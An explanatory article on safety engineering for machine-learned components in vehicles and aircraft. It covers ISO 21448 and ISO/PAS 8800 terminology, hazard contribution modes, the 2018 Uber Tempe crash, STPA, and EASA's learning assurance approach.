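Safety analysts already list the ways a sensor can fail and estimate how often each will happen. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends this practice to learned components in its concept paper on machine learning applications. Analysts don't assign failure rates to conventional software, but EASA expects the developer of a learned component to list its failure modes and conservatively estimate the probability of each from measured performance.

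The main argument for calling a wrong output a fault is that system designers need to know how often the component will be wrong. If a car may miss only so many stop signs a year, its designers have to know how many the camera will miss before they can decide whether to add a map or a second sensor. A verdict of "correct" doesn't give them that number. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how the number might enter the analysis of an emergency braking system with a camera. Its fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of possible causes, has separate entries for random hardware failures and for insufficient performance by the learned component. Both contribute to the probability of a malfunctioning alert.

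For a frozen network, such a probability depends on the mix of images the camera captures. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

Engineers may mistakenly treat the figure as a random hardware failure rate and multiply it by itself when they install a second copy. If a network misses 1 per cent of signs, two copies given the same images will miss the same signs, so they will fail together 1 per cent of the time, not 0.01 per cent. For two different networks trained on similar data, the rate may be anywhere between those figures. EASA therefore asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two versions are uncorrelated.

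### The case for calling it a performance limit

People don't call a car's brakes faulty for needing 40 metres to stop from 80 km/h. Similarly, a camera records little detail beyond a certain distance, and a classifier handles some kinds of image badly. On this view, the snowy sign exceeded what the classifier can do, and nothing in the classifier is broken. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 calls this a functional insufficiency, which means an incomplete specification or a performance limit that can cause hazardous behaviour without any malfunction.

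*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO 21448 opposes treating functional insufficiencies as equivalent to the faults in ISO 26262 because they need different measures. The example of the snow-covered stop sign supports this. A second processor checking the first would find nothing wrong, and neither would a code review. But a map of stop signs would help, and so would a rule against automated driving in snow.

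The separation makes more work for developers, who have to keep the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent. The same paper also finds gaps between the frameworks. It finds no clear way to validate ISO 26262's required safety concepts when sensors are noisy, and it describes ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into a verifiable performance figure for one component.

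The comparison with brakes is also weak, because a carmaker knows the stopping distance and can design around it, while no developer can list in advance all the images that a classifier will get wrong. A limit that the developer discovers only through a collision is hard to regard as part of the design. The term "performance limit" can also be too lenient. If the classifier overlooks snowy signs because a contractor labelled a thousand of them as "background", the term hides the fact that somebody did the work badly.

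### How ISO and IEC word it

Two documents from the international standards bodies give different answers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines "systematic failure" but not "fault" in its list of terms, although the later text refers to systematic faults and random hardware faults. It discusses learned components mainly as a new source of systematic failure, and mentions performance limits in a note that refers readers to ISO 21448.

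Under ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), developers adapt ISO 26262 to handle malfunctioning behaviour and extend ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. The scope statement lists three sources of undesired behaviour in AI elements: "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Hawkins applies the division between malfunctions and insufficiencies in his stop-sign example. He uses "AI error" as the general term but considers only errors that come from functional insufficiencies, leaving systematic faults in the execution platform (the computer and software that run the model) to other work. A missed sign in his example is therefore an AI error, but it need not come from a fault.

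ISO/PAS 8800 still requires developers to look for causes, and it includes a causal model of insufficiencies. As Hawkins summarises the rules, each refined safety requirement must trace either to a possible cause of an insufficiency or to something outside the component, such as a requirement on the wider system or a critical scenario. Developers must also report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the wider system, including any requirement that the component meets for only part of its range of inputs.

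Because the vocabulary differs, a supplier that sold the same person-detecting camera for factory robots and cars might record a missed person as a systematic failure for the robot and a functional insufficiency for the car. Its engineers would then plan different work for each. The conflict is less serious than it looks, because TR 5469 is guidance and sets no binding requirements, and ISO describes the road-vehicle document as an adaptation of the same general framework.

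ISO and IEC are replacing both documents. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a project for an international standard whose first part will define the terms for the series. The new scope statement refers only to risk "due to AI errors" instead of listing the three sources. That may be shorthand for all three, but ISO has not yet published the definitions.

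The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. Its first part will set terminology requirements, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry *Artificial intelligence*. A joint group of specialists in artificial intelligence and functional safety is writing the series, according to BSI, so the group has a good opportunity to settle what "fault" covers. ISO/IEC records that the third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

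### Hazards from correct outputs

While the debate about faults starts from a wrong output, Smith and colleagues start from the hazard and find that a correct output can also lead to one. They introduce the term *hazard contribution mode* for a way that a learned component's output, correct or not, can lead to a hazardous system state.

One scheme classifies a hazardous output by whether it was expected and whether it was accurate. The output was expected if the component performed as it did during validation, on inputs that the requirements cover. It was accurate if its error was within a chosen bound. This gives four modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

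A diagram in the paper compares five outputs with a bound on accuracy, a requirement and a safety threshold. To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a car is in a narrow lane, with a concrete barrier close to the lane line on its left and an empty hard shoulder on its right. A learned component estimates the distance from the car's left side to the left lane line, and a controller steers until the estimate is 30 cm. The developer counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 10 cm of the true distance, while the requirement allows an error of up to 30 cm. The safety analysis shows that the car needs to stay at least 25 cm from the line.

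| Output | Error in the estimate | True distance to the line | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm too low | 50 cm | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 cm too high | 27 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8 cm too high | 22 cm | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 20 cm too high | 10 cm | No | Yes | No |
| E | 40 cm too high | 10 cm over the line | No | No | No |

A tester who checked only accuracy would accept output C, which is unsafe, and reject output A, which is safe. If validation had shown errors of these sizes, C would belong to the "expected and accurate" mode, and D and E to the "expected with error" mode. Neither A nor B contributes to a hazard.

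An estimate 40 cm too low would fail the requirement but still be safe, because the car would only move towards the empty shoulder. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish hazard contribution modes, which by definition lead to a hazard, from failure modes, some of which are harmless. They recommend using hazard contribution modes alongside conventional failure analysis.

Even if output C shows only that the requirement was too loose, a single requirement strict enough for the worst place on the road may be impossible to meet everywhere. If the car needs 25 cm, ruling out overestimates of more than 5 cm would work beside this barrier. But the safe limit changes along the road, and an overestimate of 8 cm would do no harm in a wide lane with nothing next to it.

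Smith and colleagues give an example of an expected and accurate hazard that doesn't depend on tight margins. The developers of a lane-keeping function leave temporary and removed lane markings out of the training data. At some roadworks, the component detects a removed line that is still visible and measures the distance to it correctly, and the car drifts into the next lane. In their example of an expected hazard with error, the markings are normal, but small errors from the sensors, the camera's position and the image processing combine to make the component overestimate the distance to the line.

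The example of an unexpected and accurate output comes from reinforcement learning. An unmanned aircraft learns collision avoidance from a reward, and learns that banking left is the best action in some situations. It later meets a piloted aircraft head-on at short range, in airspace where no controller separates traffic. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right so that they pass on opposite sides. The pilot banks right but the learned system banks left, so both aircraft move to the same side and may collide.

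No ground truth exists for such a manoeuvre. "Accurate" means only that the action earned the most reward, and by that standard the component made no mistake. Smith and colleagues suggest that its training data may have been unbalanced, or that validation may have covered too few combinations of aircraft type, speed and approach angle.

In the last example, classed as "unexpected with error", a pedestrian in dark clothes stands against a dark background. The component had good average detection figures, but it misses this person, so the car doesn't brake.

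The categories are less definite than their names suggest, and analysts have to agree on what to compare an output with before they can agree on its mode. The measurement at the roadworks is accurate as the distance to a painted line, but wrong as the distance to the edge of the lane. A reviewer who compared the aircraft's action with the rules of the air, rather than with the reward, would call it an error.

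"Unexpected" has a similar problem, since even good average figures imply that the component will miss some pedestrians, and only the particular misses are unexpected. Smith and colleagues accept that the expected and unexpected modes differ little conceptually. They separate the two because developers can largely prevent expected hazards through better data and training objectives, while handling unexpected hazards depends more on detection and recovery during operation. They give examples but no measurements, and don't claim that the scheme is complete.

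### What to repair and what to report

The choice of term matters most after an accident. Suppose a car drives past the snow-covered stop sign and hits a cyclist, although its classifier met the 99 per cent requirement.

An engineer who calls the missed sign a systematic fault has to find and correct its cause. The investigator can report a defect that exists in every car with the same software, which is useful to a regulator considering a recall. But the cause is hard to find. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a position paper on robots controlled by large learned models, points out that retraining a whole model is expensive and may not remove the fault. The paper's goal is to identify which internal components caused a particular failure, and to what degree. Most existing methods for studying the inside of a network are designed to establish what a component generally does across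 many inputs, but an investigator needs to know what it did in one incident. The paper lists four open research tasks, so investigators can't yet rely on this kind of diagnosis.

If the safety analysis gives a probability of missing a sign, the engineer compares it with the observed rate of misses. Suppose the analysis allows one miss per million signs, and the fleet passes 10 million signs a year. Ten misses a year are then within the allowance, and one of them may have caused the collision. The investigator would have to report that the system performed as predicted, which gives the engineer nothing to repair. If the fleet missed 20 signs in a year, the investigator would have good reason to doubt the original estimate, because independent misses at the allowed rate would total 20 or more in fewer than one year in a hundred.

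EASA suggests that developers go beyond an error rate and characterise the operating conditions in which errors are unusually common. It also expects the data recorded in service to allow an analysis of possible root causes. An engineer who followed this advice would probably find that the misses cluster in snow.

Calling the missed sign a performance limit focuses the inquiry on the snow from the start. The engineer can add snowy images to the training data, add a map, or stop the car from driving itself in snow until a better classifier is ready. Only the last option works immediately, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. The investigator reports the condition and asks whether the developer knew about it. The records that ISO/PAS 8800 requires should help answer that question. But the investigator may describe the snow very well without asking who chose the training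 images.

None of these terms would help much with the aircraft that banked left. An investigator looking for a wrong output would find that the component chose the action with the highest reward. With the hazard contribution modes, the investigator could at least classify the event as an unexpected and accurate output, and the engineer would know to examine the reward and the validation scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest penalising known precursors of a hazard during training, which here would mean a penalty for banking left in a head-on encounter.

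Engineers can use different terms for the same kind of accident, depending on whether any step of the development departed from its plan. Suppose the developer listed snow in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work, and planned to collect images for each condition. If the snowy images are missing, the data contain a fault that the developer can correct. If the images are present and correctly labelled but the classifier still misses one snowy sign in a hundred, no step clearly needs correction, so "performance limit" is the better term. The investigator should then report both the condition and the measured rate.

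## How can a system be hazardous when nothing has failed?

An automated truck that reverses into a pedestrian because of a blind spot has not malfunctioned, so on the usual reading of ISO 26262 there was no hazard. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases. Its first full edition, published in June 2022, applies to functions, from driver assistance to full automation, that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. ISO (2022) considers the problem particularly relevant to machine learning. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call SOTIF "the crucial gap" in the legitimate use of learned components.

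The new definition of a hazard only replaces the item's malfunctioning behaviour with "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". The truck's blind spot now matters because the truck moves dangerously, even if none of its parts has failed. Both standards define harm as injury to people, so a dented parked car doesn't count.

The list of terms in ISO 21448 has no entry for "hazardous behaviour", which makes the definition look circular. In practice the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous, for example by setting limits on how hard and for how long a car may brake without reason.

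### Insufficiencies and their triggers

The hazardous behaviour comes from a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. ISO gives the example of a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. Performance limits include a sensor's range and a computer's speed. ISO accepts that "one could interpret" both kinds of insufficiency as systematic faults, but it handles them separately from those faults.

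An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy at telling signs from vehicles, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend.

With learned components, developers may have to correct a gap in the specification by changing the data. *What's Really Different with AI? (2025)* works through an example in which a car passes a row of parked vehicles and fails to allow for a pedestrian hidden behind them. The specification doesn't mention hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in one of them. The resulting requirement is that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. If the developer meets that requirement and the car still fails to slow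 down, the remaining problem is a performance limit.

Misuse can contribute to a hazard in two ways. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city may trigger the hazardous behaviour directly. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car can't correct its steering errors, but doesn't cause them. ISO calls this indirect misuse. If the car should detect a sleeping driver and can't, that is a second functional insufficiency.

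### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles a marked crossing correctly in tests | Area 2: engineers know that low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested junction that the car would handle well | Area 3: a reflection that nobody has considered makes the car brake |

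Developers aim to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the process clause by clause. Developers start from the specification and look for hazardous behaviour that could follow from it. They can set aside behaviour that people can generally control or that would injure nobody. For the rest, they choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate taken from traffic statistics.

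Next they search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they improve the design, restrict where the function may operate, or arrange for a person to take over, then repeat the analysis. If the change works, a scenario moves from area 2 to area 1.

Developers can't write tests for scenarios they haven't thought of, so they explore area 3 through long road trials and simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates obstacle layouts and runs an autonomous system's navigation software through them in a simulator. If the system crosses a safety limit, the framework labels the layout an area 3 scenario. The label is accurate only at the moment of discovery, because once developers know about the scenario, they can treat it as area 2.

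Some unknown scenarios will remain, and the developer has to show that their combined risk is acceptable. An annex to ISO 21448 does this for false alarms in emergency braking. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of A per kilometre, the probability of driving τ kilometres without one is e^(−Aτ). The developer chooses a small probability α of passing a system that is worse than the limit, and solves for the distance:

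τ = −ln(α) / A

With α at 5 per cent, −ln(α) is about 3. If human drivers had one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, and the developer used that rate as the limit, the car would have to drive 6 million kilometres without a false alarm. The car fails the test if it raises a single false alarm, and the developer can't extend the drive to compensate. If only one false alarm in ten leads to a collision, the limit on false alarms can be ten times higher and 600,000 kilometres are enough.

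For highly automated cars, the same calculation gives distances too long for any company to drive. Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the distance, including simulation and tests of selected scenarios, and conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.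 The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, in turn | Along the next lane or nowhere, in turn |
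| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to use maximum braking merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02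 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. Under the system's own limits on deceleration and on how quickly deceleration could build up, a stop from that speed takes about 42 metres.

ISO published its standard after the crash and wrote it for series-production vehicles, so Uber could not have been following it. Its terms are still a good way to separate the causes of the crash. The specification was insufficient in at least three respects: the design didn't consider jaywalkers, it discarded an object's history after reclassification, and it didn't allow hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. The unstable classification was a performance limit. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

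The operator's inattention was indirect misuse. The NTSB named it as the probable cause of the crash and calculated that she had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The car had a camera facing her, but Uber rarely used the recordings, and only afterwards.

Other causes were organisational. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and its safety risk assessment was inadequate. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the companies considered the two incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. ISO 21448 has a clause on managing safety work, but it doesn't define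 a term for organisational causes.

An analysis limited to malfunctions would have covered a failed lidar (the laser sensor), a stopped computer or unresponsive brakes. None of these occurred, and a duplicate computer running the same software would have waited the same second. The missing rule for jaywalkers and action suppression were not malfunctions, because in both respects the car did what its designers had intended. The wrong classifications might count as malfunctions, since ISO 26262 includes departures from design intent. Uber's remedy was to redesign the software. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

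### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an analysis that doesn't start from component failures at all. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. They then ask how each command could produce the hazard. For the brake command from a learned driving controller, the answers might be:

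| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | No braking while a pedestrian walks into the car's path |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time or place | Hard braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts when the car can no longer stop |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes when a signpost briefly hides the pedestrian |

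The first example is an unsafe control action even if every component works. The resulting safety constraint is that the controller must brake whenever a pedestrian is moving into the car's path. Analysts then look for reasons the controller might violate it. Its model of the situation may be wrong, as the Uber system's was when it predicted that the woman would stay still. Its training may have rewarded a smooth ride too highly, or a correct command may not have reached the brakes. Like the hazard contribution modes of Smith and colleagues, this approach can find hazards that involve no wrong output.

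STPA treats people and organisations as controllers too. The Uber operator controlled the car, and managers controlled the operator through training, staffing and supervision. If managers do not act when an operator repeatedly looks at a phone, that is a missing control action, like the missing brake command, so analysts can include the organisational causes at Tempe in the same diagram as the technical ones. However, STPA does not produce probabilities. Developers can use it to show that a missing brake command is dangerous, but they still need road data or other evidence to estimate how often it will happen.

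The two approaches can be combined. ISO 21448 lists the STPA handbook by Leveson and John Thomas in its bibliography, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality (2025)* describes several combinations. In one, researchers used STPA to find hazardous control actions in a lane-keeping system and the conditions that might trigger them. In another, researchers derived safety requirements for learned perception and linked them to measurable properties such as performance.

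The analysis is harder for an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Analysts can still write down the unsafe control action, but an investigator would struggle to find out what representation of the road led to the missing command. The Uber log recorded each classification and predicted path, whereas an end-to-end network may have no separate value for either.

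### Too many rare surprises

Both methods help developers find hazards before release. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that there may be too many to find. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each have an unsafe surprise every million miles:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
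| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Result of a billion miles of testing | Each kind appears about 10 times | About 1 per cent of the kinds appear |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix what they saw | Much longer, since they may have fixed everything | 1.01 million miles |

The second car's surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind is very rare but together they make up a large part of the risk. A billion test miles produce about a thousand surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing them still leaves about 99,000 kinds, so the car is hardly any safer.

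This objection applies more strongly to fixing hazards one at a time than to measuring the total risk. A billion miles of testing is enough to show that either car encounters a surprise about once every million miles. If that rate is acceptable, the developer doesn't need a list of the 100,000 kinds of surprise. Further testing will do little to reduce a rate that is too high, though it will confirm the problem.

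*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception (2023)* points out that developers can't anticipate every rare case, yet under ISO 21448 they have to determine how much such cases add to the remaining risk. A rare case may be an odd traffic situation or an unusual patch of pixels, and some rare cases are easy for the network to handle. Developers therefore can't estimate the risk by counting the situations missing from their data.

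But some unknown hazards are common. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. People often cross city streets away from crosswalks, and the designers could have accounted for this without more test driving.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can make specifications complete enough before release. However, the standard allows some unknown scenarios to remain if their total risk is acceptable, and the work continues after release. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, under which manufacturers monitor vehicles in the field, evaluate and resolve new problems, and check whether their pre-release risk estimate was accurate.

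A large fleet covers far more distance than any test programme. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 10 billion miles. If they were all like Koopman's second car, they would encounter about 9.5 per cent of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in the first year. Fixing all of those would raise the distance between surprises to 1.1 million miles. After ten years the fleet would have encountered 63 per cent of the kinds, and fixing them all would raise the distance to 2.7 million miles. Monitoring therefore reduces the risk, but slowly, and members of the public are the first to encounter each surprise.

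The calculation also assumes that the manufacturer notices every surprise. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing (2018)* argues that the vehicle itself needs to detect unfamiliar situations, so that it can stay safe without knowing the right answer. Robotaxi companies now use remote staff for many such situations. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes these staff as essential but warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the cases where they should ask for help.

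### Applying the standard to learned perception

ISO began work on a second edition of ISO 21448 in October 2025, and *ISO/WD 21448*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists it as a working draft in July 2026. ISO's published scope statement for the new edition keeps the two kinds of functional insufficiency. Researchers are testing how well the 2022 edition works for learned components, and one difficulty is determining whether evidence from one set of conditions is valid in another.

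Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for software that finds cars in lidar data. They trained groups of four networks on each of two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They measured the uncertainty of each detection by how much the networks disagreed about the car's position, or by how little confidence the networks had that a car was there. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Patel and Jung set the threshold in one condition so that wrong detections made up no more than a chosen share of those accepted, then reused it in another condition.

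One threshold kept the average share of wrong detections at 9 per cent in clear weather, within a trial limit of 10 per cent. In rain, the average rose to 17 per cent, because a higher proportion of detections were wrong and because of how the wrong ones were spread over the frames. A common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections didn't reveal the problem, and rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy scenes also had different locations and traffic, so the rain itself may not have been the cause.

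Some thresholds met a stricter limit of 1 per cent in the new condition, but they accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. The software that plans the car's path would then have received no information about most of the cars that the networks had correctly found.

Even these results depend on treating each frame as independent evidence. Frames half a second apart show almost the same scene, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted frames, but only 5 did when they counted recordings, and none of those 5 was at a limit of 1 per cent or stricter. To show that a threshold meets a 1 per cent limit in one condition, such as rain, a developer needs about 370 independent recordings of that condition, with no wrong detections among the detections accepted. Patel and Jung had between 9 and 12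 recordings of rain for each test. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for road testing, where the required distance is also a small constant divided by the limit.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features (2026)* recommends dividing the overall acceptance criterion into separate targets for each class of scenario. Separate targets would reveal a detector that performs well on average but badly in rain. But each target needs its own independent data, and data on the rarest conditions, where evidence matters most, will take the longest to collect.

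The evidence is much more limited for end-to-end driving. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning may be one reason retraining fails, since engineers can't easily work out which new examples will remove an unwanted behavior. If he is right, monitoring in the field will find hazards that the manufacturer can't reliably correct. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, but an end-to-end network may contain no such rule for an engineer to rewrite.

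## What has aviation put in place of a complete specification?

Aviation authorities normally check software against written requirements. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that such requirements may not fully describe behaviour learned from data. Its alternative is to examine the data, the training and the conditions in which the component will operate.

EASA calls this work learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper defines the term as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, "that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must then satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise sufficiently and be robust. The wording on errors comes almost unchanged from conventional development assurance, but the wording on performance is new. Nobody would certify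 a conventional spoiler controller that gave the right command only 99 per cent of the time, but the requirements for a learned component include a percentage of this kind.

The concept paper isn't law. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA applies it through special conditions for individual projects and has already done so for several manufacturers and suppliers.

### The component and its conditions

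A neural network usually depends on other code. In a landing camera, for example, some code crops and rescales each picture before the network processes it, and more code turns the network's output into an angle the pilot can use. If the rescaling code blurs the runway's edges, the network may miss the runway, and testing the network alone wouldn't reveal the problem. In their draft standard ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US), SAE International and EUROCAE group the network and this code into an ML constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system.

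EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system and includes weather, geography and operating limits. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the ML constituent and is more detailed, because developers use it to select training data and later to monitor the data in service. If the OD of a landing aid is daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, the ODD might add the height of the sun, its direction relative to the camera and the distance to the runway. Carmakers usually apply the term ODD to the whole driving function, which is closer to EASA's OD, so a supplier to both industries has to check which meaning a customer intends.

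Some ranges depend on others. An aircraft 300 metres to one side of the runway still has time to line up if it is 5 kilometres away, but at 500 metres away it should already have abandoned the landing. EASA therefore lets developers define the range of one parameter according to the value of another. Otherwise, they would have to collect pictures of approaches that no pilot would continue.

### Words for data and behaviour

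EASA wants the data to be both complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in about the same proportions as in service. The two aims can conflict. If one approach in 5,000 takes place in blowing snow, a representative set of 10,000 pictures, each from a different approach, will contain about two snowy ones, far too few to learn from. The developer can add 1,000 more snowy pictures, but then the average error on the enlarged set no longer predicts the average error in service. The developer can also train on the enlarged set and measure on a separate representative one, but that measurement will barely test performance in snow.

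A system's operating conditions also include the people who use it. The FAA gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnicities than others. It treats this disparity as a safety matter and expects the designer to show that the monitor works across the entire pilot community.

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. Elsewhere in certification, "validation" means checking that a specification is correct, which has little to do with comparing models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft ED-324 uses both senses, with one process that prepares a validation dataset and another, called ML validation, that checks the constituent's requirements and architecture.

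Generalisation is adequate performance on data that the developer didn't use in training. If a model is wrong on 1 per cent of its training pictures and would be wrong on 3 per cent of new ones from the same source, the generalisation gap is two percentage points. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe robustness as resilience to small changes or noise in the input, together with acceptable behaviour in adverse or abnormal conditions. A model can generalise well and still not be robust, because it can be right about most new pictures but wrong whenever somebody alters a few pixels.

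"Unintended behaviour" is the least settled of these terms. At industry meetings, the FAA has defined a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD, and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. This makes behaviour easy to classify, because nobody has to decide what the designers wanted. But if a landing camera mistook a motorway for a runway on a clear day, well within its ODD, the mistake would count as intended behaviour with a large error. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE uses the term in a more ordinary sense, saying in its statement of concerns that gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour. Such gaps may well lie inside the ODD. An applicant who claims to have ruled out unintended behaviour should therefore state which meaning applies.

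The two sides also disagree about what evidence matters most. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process rather than evaluation of the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data |
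| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Modelling data that cover all valid input values |

The FAA has good reason for concern, because a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor model. But most of these measurements depend on the test data, and an assessor can't tell from a low error rate whether the developer chose easy pictures. Records of how people collected and labelled the data come from the process, so an authority needs evidence from both the process and the measurements.

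### One function from start to finish

Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. For a learned component, EASA and the joint committee use a W, made of two Vs. The first V covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained model, and the second covers the model's implementation on the aircraft.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) works through this process for collision avoidance. Its example is HCAS, a small open-source program that tells an aircraft whether to turn away from another one. HCAS was inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

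**Intended operation.** EASA asks the applicant to list the people who will use the system, divide the tasks between them and the system, and describe scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly. The answers determine which of three AI levels applies. These levels are separate from assurance levels. HCAS would be at Level 1 if a pilot decided whether to follow its advice. It would be at Level 2 if the aircraft turned automatically while a person supervised and could override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person at most monitors it remotely.

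The constituent takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. The ODD defines the operating conditions by giving the permitted values of each input. HCAS has an exact but very narrow ODD. It covers distances up to 56,000 feet and fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for the real system covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots.

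**Data.** Engineers had already calculated a score for each of five advisories at every point on a grid of these inputs: no turn needed, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. The advisory with the highest score is the correct answer for training. The training data include all of the grid's roughly 2.15 million points.

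The real system's tables are too big to fit on the aircraft's computer. One version of the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers hope to replace most of the table with a neural network that approximates it.

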